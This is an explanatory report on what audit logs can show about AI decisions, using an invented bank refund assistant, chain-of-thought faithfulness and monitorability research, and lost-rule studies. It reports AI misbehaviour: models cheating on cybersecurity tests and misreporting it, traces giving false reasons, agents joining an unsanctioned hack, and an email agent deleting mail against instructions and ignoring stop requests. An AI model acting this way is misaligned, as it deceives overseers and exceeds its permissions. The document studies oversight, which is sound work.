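By default, the library saves only fingerprints of customers' requests and the model's responses. This protects privacy, but nobody can recover a conversation from its fingerprints. If the bank had kept nothing else, it could only check in April whether a copy kept by someone else was genuine.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting fingerprints in the audit trail and the full text in a separate store with stricter access. This also makes personal data easier to delete, because the bank can remove a customer's conversation from the store without breaking the hash chain. Removing it would break the chain if the text itself were part of it. If a text is short or predictable, someone could guess it and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the bank should mix in a secret random value before computing the fingerprint.

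The extra time and storage that fuller logs require are usually weak reasons not to keep them. Nian and colleagues report that checking and signing each tool call typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond. The second ledger in Dai and colleagues' main test could have been only slightly larger than the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times their size because the researchers kept every rewritten copy. If the bank's assistant had 10,000 conversations a day and each full trace took up 200 kilobytes, a year of traces would take up about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Busier systems can produce far more, and searching millions of entries is harder than storing them.

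Privacy is the stronger objection to detailed logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that they can expose private records, passwords and employees' actions to developers and auditors who have no need to see them. It calls for limits on what logs may be used for, who can read them and how long an organisation keeps them, and for a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. To investigate the 450 euros, the bank needs only the trace of one session and the documents behind it, not everything the customer has ever written to the assistant.

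The bank could reasonably keep the full trace of any session in which the assistant made a decision about money until the deadline for complaints has passed, and delete the text of other conversations much sooner. It would have to count refusals as decisions, because if it kept only sessions with a payment, it would have no evidence when a customer complained that the assistant had wrongly refused a refund.

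## Can a record show what an AI system believed?

A record can show what information an AI system received, and sometimes what conclusion its software stored before it acted. No record can yet reliably show what a language model took to be true. The closest thing in most logs is the reasoning trace the model writes before it answers. Researchers have repeatedly found traces that omit something that influenced the answer, so a trace is useful evidence but not a complete record of the computation.

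### Three meanings of "believed"

Someone who asks what the bank's assistant believed when it refunded the 450 euros may mean any of three things:

| Meaning | Example from the refund | Can a log store it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system received | The table of charges, the customer's account of the outage, the limit of 500 euros | Yes, if the application saves the final prompt |
| What it wrote while reasoning | "The outage probably caused these charges" | Yes, if the model's supplier releases the text |
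| What its activations represented | A pattern of numbers that stands for "this customer's account is true" | In principle, but the data is enormous and hard to interpret |

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its network for each token it reads or writes. They determine the next token, and the software normally discards them afterwards.

A false story in a saved prompt doesn't show that the model accepted the story. The assistant might have paid simply because 450 was below the limit.

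### A car that logged its classifications

Some AI systems store their conclusions explicitly, which makes an investigation much easier. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its account as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

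The car's software gave each object a label, such as "vehicle", and used the label to predict where the object would go. Investigators could therefore work out what the software had taken Herzberg for as the car approached:

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg by radar before she entered the car's lane, and labelled her a vehicle |
| Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds | Kept tracking her, but changed the label several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
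| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent |

Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the labels the system gave her. But *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the board as saying that the system never accurately classified her as a pedestrian. The board's account is more reliable because the board had the data.

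The labels are good evidence of what the software acted on, because engineers built it to act on them, but they don't explain why the design failed. According to Fortune (2019), the board found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A log has no entry for a possibility that its designers left out, so investigators had to learn of this omission from the design and the people who knew it.

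Investigators also needed Uber to explain its safety arrangements. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, which did not work while Uber's computer was driving. Uber said its system relied on an attentive operator to intervene. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. A log could have shown that Volvo's braking was off, but not why Uber considered an operator sufficient.

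Uber later told the board that its newer software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. To check a claim like this, an investigator needs the raw sensor data as well as the labels, which show only how the old software interpreted that data.

After the crash, the board recommended that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, require companies that test such cars to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) repeated the recommendation in its reply. Self-assessments could record some of the design reasons missing from the car's log. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

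UN Regulation No. 157, the main international recording rule, requires less than Uber's own log recorded. It took effect in 2021 and covers cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's help. The cars must store events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. These entries help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but the regulation doesn't require a history of how the software classified each object.

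### The hint experiment

Unlike the car's labels, a sentence in a language model's trace has no fixed role. It becomes part of the context and can influence what the model writes next, but the model can also reach the same answer without it. Researchers therefore change something that should affect the answer and check whether the trace reflects the change.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

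In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. An auditor would find a false argument harder to notice than an omission, because the trace would look complete.

The percentages apply to two old models, and may understate how faithful even those models' traces were. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the steps in a trace without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

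A model might also have given the hinted answer without the hint. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the bank suspects that an outdated table of charges is causing wrong refunds. It runs the saved prompt 100 times with the old table and 100 times with a corrected one, using a dummy payment tool. The assistant pays the refund in 50 runs with the old table and 20 with the corrected one.

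At least 30 of the 50 refunds therefore happened because of the old table. Now suppose that the trace gives the table as a reason in 25 of the 50. All 25 could be among those 30, in which case the traces revealed the real cause 83% of the time. But 20 of them could be among the refunds that would have happened anyway, which leaves only five of the 30, or 17%. In general:

```
R           = (p1 - p0) / p1
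lower bound = (d + R - 1) / R
upper bound = d / R
```

p1 is the share of runs that produce the outcome when the suspected cause is present, p0 is the share that produce it when the cause is absent, and d is the share of those outcomes for which the trace reveals the influence. A bound below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. Fu and colleagues point out that a common score for how easy a model is to monitor uses only the upper bound. The bank should calculate both bounds before it relies on the assistant's stated reasons.

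### Right answers with invalid traces

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning before it was sound. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), using artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, a model should add the 21 glands to the 18 ilea. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it still gets 39, but from the wrong quantity.

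The researchers trained small models only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. On such problems, nearly all correct answers came with valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, as in the manatee example.

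The bank's assistant could make the same mistake. The bank requires a second signature for payments above 500 euros, and the prompt also sets the refund limit at 500 euros. If the assistant confused the two rules in its trace, the trace would still contain the right number and the payment would still be permitted. Nobody would notice until one of the limits changed.

In another test, the researchers trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 82% of the familiar kind of problem correctly, though they never produced a valid trace. Most of their success was on short problems. On problems longer than those they had trained on, they did little better than if they had always answered zero. So a model can sometimes solve an easy task without a sensible trace, but a harder task may depend on one.

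The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace might accurately reflect a faulty computation that happened to give the right result. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring a valid trace from a correct answer, but it doesn't show how often a modern assistant's trace misrepresents its computation.

### A useful trace may still be unfaithful

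Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason matches what produced the output. Monitorability is how reliably a person or program can use a trace to detect a particular kind of behaviour. The two properties need separate tests because a reviewer can still notice a suspicious sentence in a misleading trace, and may be unable to judge a faithful trace if it is too technical.

Suppose the assistant had raised the idea, in its trace for the disputed refund, of paying just to end a long conversation, then wrote that this was a bad reason, but paid anyway. The idea may have influenced the payment despite the apparent dismissal, or the assistant may have paid for another reason. The trace alone could not show which. To test this, the bank could remove the passage, let the model continue from there many times, and see whether the decision changed. The trace would still be useful for monitoring, because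 it would give the bank something to investigate.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found in experiments that the two properties can differ. They asked models to look for security flaws in code, then had a jury of three other AI models judge the analyses. The jury could see the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis that blamed a security flaw on a mechanism that could not have caused it. The jury judged the traces poorly, but its errors don't show whether the traces were faithful.

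In a second experiment, the researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to find a compact mechanism behind the changes. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the traces were faithful, or even that the monitor had needed them.

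*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between the steps a model took and why it gave a certain answer. The bank's trace might accurately show that the assistant added up three charges to get 450 euros, but not show that it approved the refund because the customer had threatened to complain.

### Models need their traces less than they used to

By late 2026, models could do considerably more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how much a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control what the trace contains, both of which can make traces less informative. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without a trace, and some architectural changes had the same effect.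 Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over the trace.

The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers stress that a model's control over its trace does not prove deception. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors.

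The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached similar conclusions. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts. It found that current oversight methods largely worked, but depended on properties of AI systems that were likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties.

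In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier model AISI had tested managed problems of about six minutes. An outside estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. The same team had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

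A refund decision takes a member of staff a few minutes. Performance on maths problems is a poor guide to customer service, but a current model may well be able to decide such a case without writing out any reasoning. So if the written policy doesn't appear in the model's trace, the bank can't conclude that the policy had no influence.

Models have also become much better at following instructions about what to write in a trace. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for traces of about a thousand tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. AISI found that models still struggle to follow them over tens of thousands of words, and it has no figures on how often models do this in real use.

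A model's instructions can affect its trace even if nobody wants to hide anything. Suppose the bank instructs the assistant in its prompt never to discuss internal policies, to keep them from customers. The model might apply the instruction to its trace as well, and an auditor would then find no mention of the refund policy. Anyone who reads a trace as evidence should also read the instructions the model was given about what to write.

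Asking a model afterwards what it believed is a poor substitute for a record made at the time. In July 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated, while others considered whether an action counted as cheating and took it anyway. When AISI asked the models later, they acknowledged what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

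### Summaries in place of traces

An organisation that rents a model often cannot save the raw trace because the supplier does not release it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the large suppliers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the tokens it used. Anthropic could return its models' reasoning as full text or as a model-written summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default.

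Suppliers have understandable reasons to restrict access to raw traces. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and that the traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked even AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

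A summary can lose exactly the part that an auditor needs. In this invented example, the bank's log contains only the second text:

```
raw trace
The table shows 450 euros in charges. The customer blames the outage,
but I can't see an outage on this account. The policy says 100 euros
and my instructions say 500. The instructions probably take priority.
I'll refund it.
```

supplier's summary
Checked the customer's charges and confirmed that the refund was
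within the limit.
```

Every word of the summary could be defended, but it leaves out that evidence of an outage was missing and that the two limits conflicted. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can drop doubts and changes of mind and make reasoning look more coherent than it was. They recommend that anyone who makes a claim based on a trace specify which version they saw, which steps of their argument they tested, and which they only assumed.

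The bank should label summaries as summaries in its log and check whether its supplier's default setting omits the reasoning altogether. Its contract could also require the supplier to keep the raw traces of disputed cases and show them to an independent investigator. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces, because outsiders cannot otherwise check the developers' claims about how informative the traces are.

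### Reading activations afterwards

A trace may be unfaithful, so an investigator would ideally look at the computation itself. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a property from a model's activations. The bank might train one on hundreds of old claims that staff had labelled true or false, then apply it to the disputed conversation. The result might suggest whether the model had represented the customer's story as true.

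Storing all activations would be impractical. A large model might have 80 layers, each computing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 6.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 5,000 tokens. The text of the same conversation would fit in a few dozen kilobytes.

Fortunately, an investigator can usually recompute them. Li and colleagues fed the original prompt and the model's saved trace back through the model as fixed text and recorded the activations as it read them. The bank would need to keep:

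- the exact prompt, trace and answer, including any parts hidden from the customer;
- the exact weights of the model and the software that ran it;
- labelled examples for training and testing the probe.

A bank that runs a model with public weights could keep all of this. If the bank rents a model, only the supplier can. A summary of the trace would not be an adequate substitute, because the model did not write the summary.

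The results so far are not good enough to settle a dispute. Li and colleagues' probes detected quite reliably whether a trace contained a particular step, such as identifying a security flaw. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, and the probes' advantage over that classifier was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's. The probes may therefore have detected the content of the text the model was processing rather than how the model had reached its answer.

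To test whether the pattern found by one probe influenced the model's answers, the researchers blocked it and had the model answer again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they blocked random patterns instead. This is some evidence that the pattern influenced the answers, though it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It also describes an effect across many cases, so it can't tell the bank whether the pattern changed the verdict in the one case it is asking about.

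AISI likewise concluded in its May report that methods of reading a model's internals were promising but not yet mature enough to make up for weaker traces. Keeping the necessary data, including the weights and the exact text, is still sensible where it costs little, because without it nobody could later apply better methods to old cases.

### Is an imperfect trace better than none?

Many researchers accept all these weaknesses and still want to preserve traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces should not be abandoned for missing some misbehaviour, because every known method of oversight does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

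Traces can also help after an incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in an unsanctioned hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI later said that its trace monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the activity. The evaluation group METR read the agents' raw traces and, according to Puduppully and colleagues, found agents coordinating and recruiting others into risky experiments, as well as one that considered sacrificing its own success for the group. A list of tool calls might have revealed some of the coordination, but probably not that an agent considered this sacrifice.

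Extra evidence can make a reader's judgement worse. The best example is a safety simulation described by Exame, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to find violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full traces. A plausible explanation in the trace may have led it to judge an action acceptable. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

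So an imperfect trace is usually worth keeping, but the bank should be careful about how people use it. A reviewer could judge the refund from the payment, the account data and the rules before reading the trace. The trace is most valuable when it points to something the reviewer can check elsewhere. If it mentions an outage, for example, the reviewer should look for the outage in the bank's own systems.

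For decisions about money, the bank could also make part of the assistant's state explicit, as the design of the Uber car did. Before each refund, the assistant would have to fill in fields for the cause of the charges, the evidence for it and the limit that applies. The payment software would refuse the refund if the outage was not in the bank's records or the amount exceeded the limit. The fields might still not match what the model's activations represented, but the bank would know that the payment had depended on them because its own software enforced that condition.

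## How does a record lose the rule that was meant to govern?

The bank could make its assistant state which limit applies before it pays a refund, but the assistant had two limits to choose from. An investigator may be unable to find the rule that should have settled the matter because nobody wrote it down beside the change, because several rules applied and nobody recorded which one prevailed, or because the log names a rule but not the version in force at the time. An AI agent can also lose a rule mid-task when its software shortens the context, and it may then do what the rule forbade.

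### A rule that nobody wrote beside the change

Keller's commit did not mention the refund policy, which still set the limit at 100 euros. This omission is normal. Sun and colleagues found no constraint in any of their 63 commits. Companies often keep their policies separately from their software, and different people write them. A reader therefore can't tell whether Keller had permission to depart from the policy or had never read it. Even a short reference to the policy would have shown that Keller knew about it.

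Some rules aren't written anywhere. If the bank's staff had always phoned customers before paying out more than 300 euros, but nobody had put this in the policy, Keller could have removed that safeguard without contradicting any document.

### A law, a policy and a manager's instruction

Suppose that the head of payments had ordered the higher limit for two weeks, and that a consumer law also covered refunds. The bank would then have had three rules to consider for the claim of 450 euros:

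| Rule | What it required |
|---|---|
| Consumer law | The bank must return any charge it took by mistake by the end of the next working day. |
| The board's refund policy | A member of staff must decide any claim above 100 euros. |
| Instruction from the head of payments, 3 March | The assistant may refund up to 500 euros by itself until 17 March. |

The law outranks the other two, but it would not have justified this refund, because the customer had no right to the money. The law also leaves the bank free to choose who decides a claim. The policy and the instruction both cover that question, and from 3 to 17 March they contradicted each other. Two common principles for such conflicts give opposite answers here. The board's policy applies if the rule from the higher authority takes precedence, but the instruction applies if the later and more specific rule does. To settle the conflict, the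 bank would have to find out whether the board had allowed the head of payments to make temporary exceptions.

By 2 April the instruction had expired, so the policy governed and the assistant should have passed the claim to staff. The answer would be different if the bank really had taken the 450 euros by mistake and the customer had complained on 10 March, when staff needed a week to deal with a claim. The bank would then have had to follow the instruction instead of the policy to meet the legal deadline. The log line would contain `"permitted": true` in both cases.

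A better record would list the rules and the one that prevailed. If the assistant had handled the claim correctly, the entry might have been:

```
claim        C-20817, 450 euros, 2 April 2026
law          no duty to pay, because the charges were correct
policy       staff must decide claims above 100 euros
instruction  ended on 17 March
prevailed    policy
action       pass to staff
```

Nobody could write this by hand for every claim, so the bank should decide how its rules rank whenever it changes a limit, and have each log entry refer to that decision. This would also stop people from picking whichever rule suits them once a dispute has begun.

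### A version that nobody kept

Suppose a clerk noticed the contradiction on 20 April and changed the limit in the refund policy to 500 euros. An investigator who opened the policy in May would conclude that the refund had been within the limit all along.

To prevent this mistake, the bank needs to log the policy version's identifier, keep a copy of that version, and know when it was in force. The date the file was saved is not enough, because a board may approve a policy in March that applies only from July, and laws often take effect long after lawmakers pass them.

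### What a policy engine records

A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to requests from other software. One widely used engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA). If the bank's payment software had to ask OPA before each refund, the rule might be:

```
allow if input.amount_eur <= 500
```

For the disputed refund, OPA's log might then contain this entry, slightly shortened:

```
{"timestamp": "2026-04-02T10:14:07Z",
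 "path": "refunds/allow",
 "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "r41"}},
 "input": {"customer": "C-20817", "amount_eur": 450},
 "result": true,
 "ids": ["limit-500"]}
```

According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry includes the policy the software queried, the input, the result and the revision of the bundle (the package of policy files). If the bank has given its rules identifiers, OPA also lists the rules it successfully evaluated.

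This is much more useful than the bank's original log line. If the bank has kept revision r41, it can look up the limit and run the same input through the same rules again. Unlike a language model, OPA should return the same result, unless a rule depends on something that changes, such as the current time or data fetched from a website. OPA can store those values too, but leaves them out if they would make an entry too large.

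The bank would know for certain that the 500-euro rule allowed the payment, but not whether it was the right rule, because OPA can apply only the rules in its bundle. If nobody had added the board's 100-euro limit or the end date of 17 March, the log would show neither. The bank could have written the end date into the rule, and OPA would then have refused the refund on 2 April.

The standard entry has no field for a rule's purpose. Some products, such as those from Styra, a company that builds on OPA, add a field for why the engine made the decision. For this refund, the reason would probably be something like "amount is within the limit", which explains the result but not why the limit was 500 euros. The bank could partly fill this gap with labels, which OPA copies from the rules into the log. A label could contain the name of the person responsible for the rule or a reference to ADR 14,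 but someone would have to keep it correct.

OPA may have made a decision even if its log has no entry for it. Administrators can configure OPA to omit whole classes of decisions, such as every decision to allow a request, and it discards entries above a set number per second. When it removes only a sensitive field, such as a password, it records in the entry which field it removed.

### Rules that disappear during a task

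OPA enforces its rules outside the language model. Many of an agent's other rules exist only as text in the model's context, and the agent's software may not keep that text. When a conversation becomes too long, the software often replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a process called context compaction. The summary is meant to help the agent continue its task, so it can easily omit a rule from the start of the conversation.

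*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this leads agents to break rules. In each session, an agent received a rule, went through a long series of harmless steps, and then got a request that conflicted with the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect. The main experiment, published in June, covered seven models and 1,323 sessions under several conditions.

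With the rule still in the context, no model ever broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. They differed widely, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The kind of rule mattered just as much:

| Rule | Sessions in which models broke it after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67% |
| Send no email outside the company | 62% |
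| Do not send status reports by email | 43% |
| Make no purchase above $100 | 43% |
| Change databases only in the approved region | 33% |
| Do not delete data from the live database | 14% |
| Do not read secret access keys | 10% |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0% |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0% |

The average is 50% for the five company-specific rules and 6% for the four general safety norms. Even without a reminder, models often refuse to disclose a social security number because they learned to do so in training, but they can't have learned there that one particular company limits purchases to $100. The bank's refund limit is also company-specific, so tests of general safety would probably not reveal that the assistant had lost it.

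An AI judge then checked whether the rule was still present in 405 shortened contexts from five of the models. The agents broke the rule 38% of the time when it was missing and never when it was present. Some of these contexts came from tests under harsher conditions, but the rates were nearly the same in 81 sessions with ordinary compaction, at 40% and 0%.

A smaller test gives better evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a long, unshortened conversation, so the conversation's length can't explain the violations. When the model received a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of sessions, and the figure fell to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

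The failure depends on both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it, although Chen concludes that only the first matters. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. With those same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%.

Every session ended with a request that conflicted with the rule, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in everyday use. Chen also kept the summaries very short. With 300 words, 88% of rules survived and the models broke 7%. With only 15 words, 23% survived and the models broke 28%. The problem also occurred outside Chen's own software. With LangMem, an existing tool for summarising conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

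The result also depends on where the rule is. Some agent software never shortens the system prompt, and when Chen put a rule there, compaction did not increase violations. Violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction when the rule was an instruction from the user, by 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool.

In the refund case, the assistant's system prompt contains the 500-euro limit, but the assistant learns of the 100-euro limit only if it looks up the written policy with a search tool. If a long conversation is then compacted, only the 500-euro limit might remain, with no sign in the context that another limit conflicts with it.

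A complete transcript could then mislead an auditor. It would still contain the policy the assistant had found earlier, so the assistant would seem to have ignored it. To discover that the model no longer had the policy, the auditor would need the summary and the exact prompt for each later model call.

### Lost rules and unchanged scores

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) found the same kind of loss in much longer tasks, in which coding agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. The agents were not allowed to copy the original or use the internet, and their code had to be their own work. On average, an agent's first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and its tenth left out 1.93, although the agents had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so an agent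 can rarely recover a rule once a summary omits it.

Part of the increase may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted their contexts more often, so they probably account for most of the later summaries.

The agents' scores hardly reflected the loss of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. With early compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse at reproducing research papers (0.38 against about 0.60) but not at rebuilding programs, the task on which it lost nearly all the rules. Salle and colleagues explain that agents save their work in files and can reread it, whereas the rules existed only in the context. A good result is therefore not evidence that an agent still had its rules.

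Agents rarely broke a rule that a summary had omitted. They did so before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary included the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are far below Chen's 38%, probably because these agents could usually take their next step without doing anything a rule covered, while Chen always tempted agents to break one.

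An auditor who finds both a missing rule and a violation should check which came first. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before its first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied at compaction. The next summaries omitted 19% of them, including only 6% of the descriptions of what to build but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An earlier study they cite found that only about 17% of users' constraints survived, but it used mostly open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting sessions off at 100,000 tokens.

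### An inbox and a missing instruction

In a February 2026 post that Willison reproduces, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described asking an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. It kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

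Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possible explanation, from someone on X who blamed other instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The agent may have lost the rule, followed a competing one, or both. The exact text the model received before the first deletion would show which instructions it still had.

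### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy is to "pin" the rules. The software keeps them out of the text it summarises and reinserts them word for word after each compaction. With pinned rules, violations fell back to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up only about 47 tokens and did not make the agents too cautious. In a test with three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the conversation.

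Pinning also makes an audit easier, because every saved prompt contains the rules the model had. But it works only for rules that somebody can quote, so it would not preserve the staff's unwritten habit of phoning customers. It also preserves outdated rules. If the bank pinned the 500-euro limit without its end date, the assistant would still have it after 17 March.

### Grok's old instructions

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. xAI blamed "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones it no longer intended to use. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to some of the software around the model had unexpectedly added them at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, and the update was live for 16 hours. xAI had blamed the incident in May on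 an unauthorised edit, but by its account this change was accidental.

xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce the views of the users it was answering, including hate speech.

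Two of the three lines look harmless on their own. Somebody presumably had a reason for them, such as making Grok's replies less stiff, but xAI did not explain in its statement who wrote them, what they were for or why it had stopped using them. The old text was still somewhere in the system, so an update could reactivate it without anyone reconsidering it. Experiments like xAI's can identify a harmful line but not why it was written.

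The public version history pointed to a different line. Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had updated Grok's published prompt to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. PolitiFact noted that the antisemitic posts followed this change, and Tufekci (2025) treated the change as a cause in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*. But xAI updated the published history by hand, and it lacked the line about offending people, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Nothing in the history showed readers that a line was missing. Both lines may have contributed, but outsiders could not test this without the full prompt Grok received.

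xAI said that it had removed the old code, reworked the system and would publish the new prompt. The bank could take similar precautions before anything goes wrong. It should delete expired instructions from the live system and keep them only in the version history, where the assistant's software won't load them by accident. Each remaining line should have an owner, a reason and, if it is temporary, an end date. If nobody remembers what a line is for, the bank can run old claims with and without it, then ask someone with authority over refunds whether it still wants the difference.

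## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

Most record-keeping rules that apply to AI systems require organisations to log what happened. Fewer require them to record why, and those usually cover the design of a system or a few important kinds of change. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company has to explain its main design choices but not the individual events in its logs. American courts go further with government agencies, holding them to the reasons they gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected an agency's reason because the Court did not believe it, even though it was well documented.

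### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups: systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The bank's refund assistant probably belongs to neither. But an AI system that assesses loan applicants would be high-risk. Suppose the bank also built one, and Keller lowered the minimum income in its instructions from 2,000 to 1,500 euros a month.

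Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 12 does not require them to record why they thought the faces matched.

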